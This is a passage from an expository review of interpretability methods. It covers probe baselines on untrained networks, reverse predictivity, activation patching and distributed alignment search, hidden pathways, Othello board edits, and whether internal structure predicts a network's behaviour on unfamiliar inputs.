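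Hewitt and Liang also probed a version of ELMo in which the layers that combine words with their context were untrained. A linear probe's selectivity was 20.6 on this version and 31.4 on the trained second layer, which suggests that the probe depended more on word identity in the untrained version. Its accuracy was nearly the same on both, at 96.3% and 96.6%, so accuracy alone would have suggested that training those layers added almost nothing.

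Kutluozen and colleagues explain why untrained networks do so well. Suppose a network computes d random features ψ₁(x), …, ψ_d(x), each a fixed function of the input with randomly drawn parameters. A smooth enough property z(x) equals the average of all possible random features, each multiplied by a suitable weight β. A probe can approximate this average with the d features that the network happens to have:

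ẑ(x) = (1/d) Σ βᵢψᵢ(x)

This works like an opinion poll, in which a random sample of people stands in for everyone. The expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where K is the largest value any feature can take, R measures how large the weights need to be, and d is the number of features. If K and R are both 1, the expected error is at most 0.01 with 100 features and 0.001 with 1,000. Properties that change more abruptly need larger weights, so they also need more features. Even an untrained network can therefore be expected to support an accurate linear readout of a smooth property if it is wide enough.

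Kutluozen and colleagues tested DINOv3, a family of image models that Meta trained without labels, on artificial scenes containing four people and two animals. They used probes to predict 12 position coordinates from the 768 activations that summarise each image. The average R² was 0.91 for the trained model and 0.66 for an untrained copy. Training clearly helped, but a researcher who had no untrained copy for comparison would find a score of 0.66 impressive. With ResNet-50, the untrained network scored slightly higher than the trained one (0.95 against 0.93).

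The untrained copy of DINOv3 scored only 0.33 when the researchers used a fixed penalty on the probe's weights instead of choosing the penalty separately for each network. The copy's activations varied much less than the trained network's, so the probe needed larger weights, which the penalty kept it from using. The same problem can occur when activations shrink on unfamiliar inputs. A fixed penalty can therefore exaggerate the effect of training.

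If a neuron's activation is s × z, where z has variance 1, a probe with penalty λ predicts s²/(s² + λ) times the true value of z. With λ = 0.01, R² is 0.9999 when s = 1 but only 0.16 when s = 0.03, even though the neuron determines z exactly in both cases.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report the same effect in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, a study of how further training affects information a network has already learned. When they scaled part of a belief state's representation down to 0.03 of its size, the R² of an unpenalised probe stayed at 0.954, but the R² of a penalised probe fell to 0.139. They therefore rescale the activations to equal variance in every direction and fit probes without a penalty.

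The same problem affects dimension counts and other measures of variance. In 172 of their runs, further training reduced one kind of information to less than a tenth of its original share of the variance, but in 153 of those, a probe still recovered it at least 90% as well as before. However, a new linear readout took longer to learn from networks that kept less of this variance. With a limited number of training steps, it did no better on the networks that kept the least than on an untrained network.

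### How much of the representation does the property occupy?

Kutluozen and colleagues add a measure called reverse predictivity, which turns an ordinary probe around and predicts the activations from the property. If z(x) is the list of hidden numbers behind a picture and f(x) is the list of activations, the score is

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − Wz(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖²

where E is an average over inputs, and W and μ give the best linear prediction. The score is the share of the activations' variance that is linear in the hidden numbers.

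The two directions give different scores for Network A in the two-number example. A probe reads x₁ perfectly on all four inputs, but the reverse score is 0.5 because x₁ accounts for only half the variance of the hidden layer. If we add 98 neurons that each have variance 1 and are unrelated to x₁, the probe still reads x₁ perfectly, but the reverse score falls to 0.01.

The reverse score also has a ceiling. A linear function of r independent numbers can move the activations in at most r directions, so it can't explain more variance than the r largest principal components do:

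C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

where λ₁ is the variance of the largest component, λ₂ that of the next, and so on. If the components have variances 5, 3, 1 and 1, the ceiling for two hidden numbers is 8/10 = 0.8. A reverse score of 0.4 is then half of what was possible.

Spectral concentration, another of their measures, tests whether the hidden numbers determine the leading directions. It rescales the r largest components to equal variance and averages the share of each one that is linear in the hidden numbers. If the shares for two components are 0.9 and 0.5, the score is 0.7, regardless of how much variance each component originally had.

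Their remaining diagnostic is how well a frozen probe transfers to another condition.

The reverse score distinguished between networks that an ordinary probe couldn't tell apart. In the simulation with two hidden numbers described near the start, ordinary R² was 1.000 for networks 1,024 neurons wide, whether or not training penalised large weights. The reverse score was 0.9935 with the penalty and 0.7841 without it, and it was about 0.2 for untrained networks. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that the penalty matters because reading a weak direction requires large readout weights. The networks trained without the penalty had learned the task just as well, so a lower reverse score doesn't mean a network has learned less.

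Spectral concentration distinguished trained from untrained networks less well as width increased. It rose from 0.16 with four neurons to 0.71 with 1,024 in untrained networks, while it stayed near 1 in trained networks.

The DINOv3 test used 10,000 scenes in each of two styles, one underwater and one set in the American West, with the same positions in both. The reverse score for the 12 coordinates was 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the untrained one. Spectral concentration was 0.26 for the trained model and 0.03 for the untrained one. Position therefore accounted for much more of the variance in the trained model than in the untrained one, but most of the trained model's variance was still unrelated to position.

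Kutluozen and colleagues tested transfer on a different summary of the same model, an average over image patches. Within one style, the mean correlation between the probe's predictions and the true positions was 0.91 for the trained model and 0.51 for the untrained one. Across styles, the correlations fell to 0.65 and 0.23. They consider this their strongest evidence for learned structure because the gap between the two models remained after a large change in appearance.

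The probes do transfer, but only modestly. Predictions that correlate at 0.65 with the truth explain only 42% of its variance, even after the best possible rescaling. Without any rescaling, frozen probes on the original summary had an R² as low as −58.8, because the activations differed in scale between the styles. The gap between trained and untrained networks also wasn't universal. An untrained copy of CLIP's image encoder transferred almost as well as the trained one (0.31 against 0.34), and an untrained ResNet-50 transferred better than the trained one (0.46 against 0.27).

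The comparison of reverse scores has the opposite result on some other datasets. Three of the datasets below contain simple pictures generated from known factors such as position, size and colour. CelebA contains photographs of faces labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Each cell gives the score for the trained DINOv3 first and the untrained one second.

| Dataset | Ordinary R² | Reverse score | Reverse score as a share of its ceiling |
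|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |
| CelebA | 0.39 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.07 |

The untrained network has a higher reverse score than the trained one on all three sets of simple pictures, although a probe recovers the factors from it no better, and usually worse. On MPI3D, dividing by the ceiling restores the trained network's lead.

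The result can also depend on how the researcher codes the factors. On 3D Shapes, the trained model's reverse score was 0.559 lower than the untrained model's when hue was coded as a point on a circle and shape was left out, but 0.075 higher when every factor was coded as its position in a list. A higher reverse score also does not mean a better model. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 compared, ordinary R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914 while the reverse score fell from 0.257 to 0.169.

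Kutluozen and colleagues use the term "linear world model" for a network whose activations vary mostly as a linear function of the chosen factors. They conclude that low scores rule out a linear world model, but high scores don't prove that the network has one. A network with low scores may still represent a factor faithfully along a curve, or in a direction with little variance, as Lampinen and colleagues found for the hard feature in their networks.

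### Is the property already in the input?

Untrained networks score well on simple pictures partly because their activations stay close to the pixels. To check this, Kutluozen and colleagues applied the same measures to the pictures themselves, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. On 3D Shapes, the raw pixels had a reverse score of 0.84.

The pixel control also changes the interpretation of the main DINOv3 result. On the scenes with people and animals, a linear probe on the pixels had an R² of 0.995, compared with 0.91 for DINOv3. The pixels' reverse score was 0.17, nearly the same as DINOv3's, and was 42% of the ceiling, compared with 31% for DINOv3. DINOv3 seems to have gained a lot of structure for position compared with an untrained network, but these two measures detect no gain over the pixels. Both comparisons are correct, because the untrained network obscures positions that are easy to read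 from the pixels, and DINOv3 preserves them much better. The pixel control doesn't cover transfer between styles, where training may have added more.

For sequences, the equivalent baseline is a probe on the recent tokens. Li and colleagues trained small networks on hidden Markov models and compared belief-state probes on these networks with probes on an untrained network and on the last eight tokens. They report that the belief states were easier to read from the trained networks than from either baseline, but they do not give the baseline scores.

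The strength of an eight-token baseline depends on the process. In the version of Mess3 described earlier, each step multiplies the difference between two observers' beliefs by 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55, ignoring what they learn from new tokens. Less than 1% of the difference is left after eight steps, so older tokens hardly matter, and beating the baseline mainly shows that the network combines the recent tokens in the right nonlinear way. One of the processes in the study by Li and colleagues has a part that changes state only 2% of the time. The corresponding factor is 0.97, which leaves 78% of the difference after eight steps. Beating the baseline on that process is much better evidence that the network carries information from further back.

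A text baseline can use the words of the prompt, as Tsatsos did for his safety probes. Researchers should also test any baseline on the unfamiliar inputs. If a probe's score falls from 0.9 to 0.6 under a shift, and the score of a probe on the raw input falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the property has probably become harder to read from the input.

### Does the method find structure in anything?

Some methods look for structure without using labels, so random labels can't test them. Sparse autoencoders, which Jerpelea used to choose his eight directions, are an example. They find thousands of directions, called features, and researchers often have a language model describe each one. A feature counts as interpretable if the model, in a separate call, can use the description to predict where the feature is active.

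Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether these scores depend on training. They fitted sparse autoencoders to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and some of these kept the trained token embeddings.

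The random and trained networks had similar interpretability scores in many settings, particularly for the larger models. Measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations were often similar too.

Heap and colleagues also tested a trained network that received fresh random numbers in place of each token's embedding. Its features scored close to chance. The trained network with its normal embeddings scored much higher, but networks with random weights also scored higher than this control, so the difference depended on each token having a consistent embedding. A researcher who had used only this control might have concluded that the features came from training.

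Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated the trained networks from the random ones. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained networks but tended to stay low in the random ones. Many features of the random networks therefore detected just one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe.

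These features are in some sense real, but it would be a mistake to credit them to training. A random network that receives a distinct vector for each token will usually pass on distinct vectors, which a sparse autoencoder can find. Heap and colleagues claim only that average interpretability scores can't show whether sparse autoencoders find more in trained networks than in random ones.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the problem extends to most methods for explaining networks. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Their standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so it found spots in the fish's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

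The paper repeats the experiment on a BERT model with random weights, testing whether the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences correlates with the principal components of each layer. Several correlations are significant at p < 0.05, as expected, since 600 tests of unrelated quantities would produce about 30 such results by chance. The usual corrections for multiple testing would remove these, but not effects that are well above chance and still no larger than those in a random network, such as the probe scores in the previous sections.

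For probes and geometric measurements, the paper recommends running the whole analysis on B randomised networks as well as the trained one. If k of the randomised networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). With 20 randomised networks, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, if the trained network scores higher than all of them, and 2/21, or about 0.095, if one of them matches it.

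Randomising every weight is only one option, and different replacements test different claims.

| What replaces the trained network | What an equally good result would suggest |
|---|---|
| The same architecture with random weights | The architecture and the input are enough to produce the result |
| The trained network with one block of layers re-randomised | The result doesn't depend on what training did to that block |
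| The same activations, randomly rotated | The result doesn't depend on individual neurons |
| A version saved partway through training | The structure was already there at that point |
| The same activations with shuffled labels | The probe can fit labels that have no connection with the activations |

Rotating the activations is a useful way to test the claim that one neuron represents one concept, but it can't test a linear probe, because a linear probe can do equally well on the rotated activations.

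None of these tests can distinguish between two explanations that fit the trained network equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as the deeper problem, and Braun and colleagues analysed the same problem in linear networks. A better result than a random network's shows that training made a difference, but many possible structures may still be consistent with that result.

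### Did the shift change something else?

A distribution shift usually changes more than the researcher intended. In studies already described, long questions received more stray punctuation marks than short ones, forced detours made taxi rides longer, and changing a microscope's focus made some images easier to analyse. Researchers can control for this by matching the familiar and unfamiliar inputs on everything except the property under test.

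Length is often the easiest property to match. The researcher can make the same number of changes to each input, compare inputs with the same number of tokens, and read the activations at the same position.

Difficulty is harder to match, but researchers can calculate it for artificial data. Suppose a network's loss rises from 0.95 to 1.25 when its inputs change, and the loss of an ideal predictor that knows about the change rises from 0.90 to 1.10. Harder inputs then account for 0.20 of the network's 0.30 increase, or two-thirds. The other 0.10 is the rise in the network's excess loss over the ideal predictor, from 0.05 to 0.15. For real data, the score of people or of a new network trained on the shifted inputs can roughly substitute for the ideal predictor's loss.

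R² is one minus the ratio of a probe's mean squared error to the variance of the property, so it can change even when the error doesn't. Suppose a probe has a mean squared error of 0.1 on both familiar and shifted inputs. If the property has a variance of 1 on the familiar inputs, R² is 0.9. If its variance is only 0.2 on the shifted inputs, R² is 0.5. Researchers can choose test inputs that give the property the same variance in both sets, or report the mean squared error alongside R².

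Artificial sequences can be matched very closely. Li and colleagues built 16,384 pairs of sequences they call twins. In their simplest processes, one hidden variable determines the reward and another is irrelevant to it. The twins have the same symbols for the relevant variable and different symbols for the irrelevant one, and the model has to act at the same positions in both. An ideal observer therefore has the same belief about the relevant variable after either sequence. If the network's decision differs between twins, the irrelevant variable must be responsible. The study uses twins to measure what a decision depends on, but pairs built the same way would also work for testing a shift.

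Even well-matched inputs can be unfamiliar in ways that nobody measured. The best protection is to compare the original change with a second one of equal size that leaves the feature of interest alone. For example, in the statement "The capital of France, a country in western Europe, is Paris", a researcher could make three typos in "France" and "Paris", then make a second version with three typos in "a country in western Europe" instead. Both versions look odd, but only typos in the names can hide what the statement claims about the capital.

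Suppose a refitted truth probe has an AUC of 0.95 on the original statements, 0.75 with typos in the important words and 0.90 with typos elsewhere. Odd spelling alone seems to account for about 0.05 of the 0.20 drop, and damage to the content seems to account for most of the rest. If both kinds of typo lowered the AUC to 0.75, unfamiliar wording would be enough to explain the drop. This comparison would help interpret the findings of Haller and colleagues, who placed typos at random. It is fair only if the two kinds of typo are equally unexpected to the model, which researchers can check by measuring perplexity.

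A similar control works for coupled inputs. Suppose a network has learned to track three independent Mess3 processes, and a researcher wants to know whether coupling the first process to the second disrupts the network's representation of the first. The researcher can test a frozen probe for the first process on sequences that couple it to the second, and on control sequences that couple the second and third instead. Both sets have the same kind and amount of coupling, but the first process stays independent in the control sequences. If the probe does equally badly on both, the cause is probably that coupled sequences in general are unfamiliar to the network. If it does badly only when the first process is coupled, that is evidence that the network's representation of the first process depends on that process being independent of the second.

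## Using internal structure to change or predict behaviour on new inputs

A structure can pass all these controls and still have no effect on the network's output. Network A, for example, holds x₂, but its output doesn't depend on x₂. To test whether an output depends on a structure, researchers change the structure and check whether the output changes, as in belief patching. A clear result on familiar inputs doesn't show whether the structure also affects the output on unfamiliar ones.

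### Replacing part of an activation

The basic experiment, called activation patching, has four steps:

1. The researcher states what one part of an activation holds and how the output should depend on it.
2. They run the network on one input, the source, and save that part of the activation.
3. They run the network on another input, the base, overwrite the same part with the saved values, and let the remaining layers finish.
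4. They compare the output with the one they predicted.

One might claim that the first hidden neuron in network A holds x₁ and the output copies it. With (1, 1) as the source and (−1, −1) as the base, patching the first neuron gives the hidden state (1, −1). The output changes from −1 to 1, as predicted. Patching the second neuron instead gives (−1, 1), and the output stays at −1, so only the first neuron affects it.

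In large networks, a variable rarely has its own neuron. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore uses gradient descent to find a subspace in which patching produces the predicted outputs, while keeping the network's weights fixed. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) apply DAS to PriceTag, a task in which a language model must say whether a price lies between two bounds. The claim is that the model compares the price with each bound and answers yes if the price passes both comparisons.

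Suppose the base input is "Is $12 between $5 and $10?" and the source input is "Is $12 between $5 and $15?" Replacing the base's result for the upper-bound comparison with the source's should change the answer from no to yes. The share of these patches that give the predicted answer is called interchange intervention accuracy. Because distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a subspace where patching gives the predicted answers, this score is informative only on pairs of inputs that the search didn't use.

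### Edited Othello boards

A well-known series of interventions uses the board game Othello, in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs they enclose. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a transformer on lists of moves without showing it a board or the rules. The moves were picked at random from the legal ones, as *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains, so the model learned which moves are legal, not how to win. More than 99% of its predicted moves are legal, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025).

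*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the main results. Nonlinear probes could recover the whole board from the model's activations, but the probes themselves might have computed it. The researchers therefore changed the activations to match a board with an edited disc, and the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one. This is much stronger evidence than the probes alone that the model uses an internal representation of the board.

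Some of the edited boards can't occur in a legal game. The game starts with two black and two white discs, and Black's first move always leaves four black discs and one white. Flipping any one of these five discs gives a board that can't occur at that point. If the model's predictions fit such a board, they can't come from a memorised game with that position. But a move's legality depends only on the lines of squares that run through it, and the model may have seen those lines in training even if it never saw the whole board.

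Later work found that linear probes and linear edits also succeed if each square is coded as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. "Mine" means black on Black's turns and white on White's, so converting one code into the other requires an XOR of the disc's colour and the player to move, which a linear probe can't compute. A researcher who had tried only colours could have wrongly concluded that the model had no linear representation of the board. Using the "mine"/"yours" coding, a linear probe in *From States to Dynamics* (2026) classified squares with 99.4% accuracy at the sixth of eight layers, across 1,000 held-out games. *MetaOthello* (2026) found that linear probes also work on models trained on a mixture of rule variants, though less well than on models trained on a single variant.

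Like belief patching, these edits don't test whether earlier layers would compute the correct board from an unfamiliar list of moves. The taxi model also had a usable map, but repeated detours made it lose track of its location.

### Activations that no input produces

An edit to an impossible board puts the network in a state that no legal game produces, and ordinary patching can also create activations that no natural input produces. Suppose all the activations for one class lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved that exhaustive patching of this kind always produces some activations outside the natural region unless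 that region is a box aligned with the coordinates. They also found that three common methods, including a version of DAS, moved activations away from their usual distribution in real models.

This matters if the unusual activation produces the predicted output through a pathway the network never normally uses. In an example by Grant and colleagues, a network sums the outputs of three ReLU neurons and assigns an input to class A if the sum is positive. Each class has two natural activations in the layer below. The researcher adds the average difference between the classes to both class B activations, expecting the network to assign them to class A.

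| Activation in the layer below | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first, after patching | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second, after patching | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches succeed, but the first works only through neuron 3, which no natural activation turns on, so its success is no evidence about how the network recognises class A. Grant and colleagues call this kind of route a hidden pathway.

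Unusual activations can also be harmless. If network A learned from coupled inputs, patching its first neuron creates a hidden state that training never produced. But the output ignores the second neuron, so the mismatch doesn't undermine the claim about x₁. Grant and colleagues stress that whether an unusual activation is harmful depends on the claim a researcher wants to support. Some effects appear only in certain contexts. In an extension of their example, the first patched activation gives class A until a separate context value rises above 0.75, and then gives class C. No natural activation gives class C unless that value is at least 1.

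One remedy is to move a patched activation to the nearest point between natural ones. In the example, this moves both patched activations to the midpoint of the two natural class A activations, where the sum is 0 and the patches lose their effect. Grant and colleagues take this loss as confirmation that the effect came through an unnatural route. That inference is weaker than it looks, because no input produces the midpoint either, and the move also undoes the second patch, which worked through a neuron the network normally uses.

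Grant and colleagues' main proposal is to add a penalty while DAS searches for its subspace. The penalty pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations that have the variable values the patch is meant to create. In a small artificial task, this reduced the distance between the patched and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. Subspaces with smaller distances also worked better on an unfamiliar group of classes. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a light penalty reduced the distance without lowering accuracy. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways are gone.

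Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether a patch's distance from natural activations can identify the misleading cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, and the researchers could switch them off to see which successful patches had depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures had AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than guessing, because the patches that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the other successful ones.

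Their alternative limits each neuron in the later layers to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same output, and measures how much of the decision disappears. In the example above, this would hold neuron 3 at 0, which removes the first patch's success and keeps the second's. The method identified misleading successes with AUCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUC fell to 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models.

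Researchers disagree about how common the problem is in unmodified models. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that some earlier examples were artefacts of how the researchers trained and evaluated their interventions. Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful patches in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models relied on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task, but only when the search excluded the subspace already known to work. The low figures can't rule out unusual combinations of neuron activations, which the method often misses.

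### Simplified descriptions that stop matching

Researchers often describe a network by the few most important directions in its activations. They can test the description by removing all other directions and running the simplified network. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) asked whether a description that passes this test on familiar data also passes on unfamiliar data.

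Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. The transformers then had to choose the right closing bracket in strings with new arrangements or deeper nesting. The second layer's attention head gives each position two lists of numbers, a query and a key, and a position attends most to the positions whose keys best match its query. The researchers simplified this head by keeping only the main directions in which the queries and keys varied across 1,000 training strings.

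With only four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. Someone using the simplified network to predict the original's behaviour would have expected failures that didn't happen.

Another simplification gave all the attention to the best-matching position. It matched the original network on familiar strings and new arrangements. On deeper nesting, the original was right only about 75% of the time and the simplified version was slightly more accurate, so relying on the simplified version would have made the network look more reliable than it was.

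The simplified queries and keys seem to have kept coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, and lost finer ones that the network needs for harder strings. Friedman and colleagues suggest that including unfamiliar strings when choosing the directions might help. That might not be enough, because important features can account for little variance, as the hard feature did in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments.

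Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified attention heads matched the originals less well on code in other programming languages, especially when the model had to repeat an earlier name. Simplifying one head reduced agreement with the original model on such names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in another language. More deeply nested Java produced no clear gap, perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next.

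### Predicting which answers will be wrong

Huang and colleagues used interventions to predict errors. They first identified the variables that Llama-3-8B-Instruct uses when it answers familiar questions correctly. Then they changed details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the currency symbol, and tested whether they could use those variables to predict which of the model's new answers were correct.

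Their first method, counterfactual simulation, is easiest to follow on sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to", where the answer is Anna. One of the model's internal variables records whether the answer is the first or the second name. To judge its answer to a new sentence, the researchers patch this variable from the new sentence into many familiar ones that the model completed correctly. If the variable holds "first", each patched run should produce the first name in its own sentence. If 18 of 20 do, the score is 0.9, and the answer is probably correct. (The method can miss some errors. If the model works out the wrong position and then uses it normally, the patches can still agree with its wrong answer.)

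The second method, value probing, does not use patching. It fits a linear classifier on familiar inputs to predict the variable's value from its subspace, then treats the classifier's confidence on a new input as the probability that the answer is correct.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's confidence in its own answer and with probes trained directly to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. They used five tasks: PriceTag, completing sentences with names, recalling facts, the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, and an instruction-following task called UnlearnHP. The table gives AUCs on familiar questions, then on one altered version of each task.

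| Method | PriceTag, new currency format | MMLU, distracting text added | UnlearnHP, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its first words | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.68 → 0.74 |
| Correctness probe, last token of the prompt | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.94 → 0.65 |
| Correctness probe, causal variables | 0.96 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.94 → 0.65 |
| Value probing | 0.89 → 0.78 | 0.80 → 0.77 | 0.77 → 0.65 |
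| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 → 0.86 | 0.79 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation performed best on eight of the ten altered versions. When the names in the sentence task came from another language, counterfactual simulation had an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.77 for the model's confidence and 0.61 for a correctness probe on the last token.

Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage to causal features, arguing that only features the model uses to make its predictions can reliably signal its behaviour. The table supports a narrower conclusion. Much of the benefit seems to come from testing what the causal variables do instead of training another probe on them. Correctness probes on these variables also lost much of their accuracy, and on two of these tasks they did no better than probes on the last token. The last token sometimes carries the causal variable, which would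 explain the near-identical scores.

Subspaces with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally predicted correctness better, but this relation disappeared among those with the highest accuracy. Some early-layer variables strongly affected the output but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily, whether or not its final answer is right.

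### Predicting which rule a network learned

A pattern can also predict behaviour without causing it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. Every true string was properly nested, like "(())", and every false one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore succeed either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar data.

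The unfamiliar strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but were improperly nested. A network that compares totals would label them all true, while one that checks nesting would label them all false. Of the 270 networks, 66 labelled every string true and 28 labelled at least 90% of them false, including three that labelled every string false. Another 18 labelled strings by the first bracket alone. They can't have been using that rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the false ones wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early in training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar data.

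To predict the rule, the researchers examined how attention heads at the end of a string attend to violations, which are positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point. In "())(", the third position is a violation. They called a head hierarchical if its attention separated violations from other positions in at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings.

Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed the nesting rule on most unfamiliar strings, but 32% of the networks that mostly followed the rule had no such head. On networks held out from the analysis, the presence of a hierarchical head predicted, with an AUC of 0.85, whether a network followed the rule. The number of layers, number of heads and penalty on large weights were better predictors, with an AUC of 0.95. But for networks whose combination of layer count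 and weight penalty was missing from the analysis, the head predicted better than these training settings. Its AUC was 0.73, while theirs was 0.54, which is close to chance.

Li and colleagues then removed the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. This lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often had large effects on unfamiliar ones. The direction depended on the kind of head:

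- Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule less after the change, as expected if the heads help to implement it.
- Sign-matching heads attend to violations only if the string ends in one, and to the other positions if it doesn't. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule more after the change. The pattern was associated with the rule but was suppressing it.

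The suppression result depends on classifying the heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. When Li and colleagues classified them on familiar strings, as they had for the predictions, removing the patterns tended to reduce use of the nesting rule for both kinds of head. Heads can change roles between the two sets of data, and 25% of those that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on unfamiliar ones. So the pattern that suppresses the rule isn't quite the same as the one that predicted its use from familiar data alone.

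A model's internal structure can predict its behaviour on new inputs while having little effect on that behaviour. Li and colleagues examined 79 language models that turn statements into questions. In the training sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules differ in a sentence such as "The dog that can't swim will bark", where only moving "will" gives a grammatical question. Models with an attention head that attended to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences were more likely to move the right verb in unfamiliar ones, with an AUC of 0.76. Removing that head's attention pattern changed how often they used the correct rule by less than one percentage point on average.

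The head may still be useful despite the lack of an effect, because other parts of the network may compensate for its loss. But the result shows that a pattern can be a useful predictor even when this test finds no causal role for it. In a more striking result from Li and colleagues, a predictive pattern suppresses its rule. They present this as proof that such cases exist, not as a general finding.

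Huang and colleagues and Li and colleagues agree that a network's internal states on familiar inputs can help predict its behaviour on unfamiliar ones. They disagree about whether a feature must be causal to do this, partly because they predict different things. Li and colleagues compare many networks, so a head that contributes nothing can still be a reliable sign of the nesting rule if the same training runs tend to produce both. Huang and colleagues predict a single model's individual answers from its activations on each unfamiliar input. A variable the answer depends on can show which answers are wrong, but a by-product of training that is present on every input can't. The question-formation result is still a counterexample to the broader claim that only causal features are reliable signals, unless the ablation missed a role the head plays.
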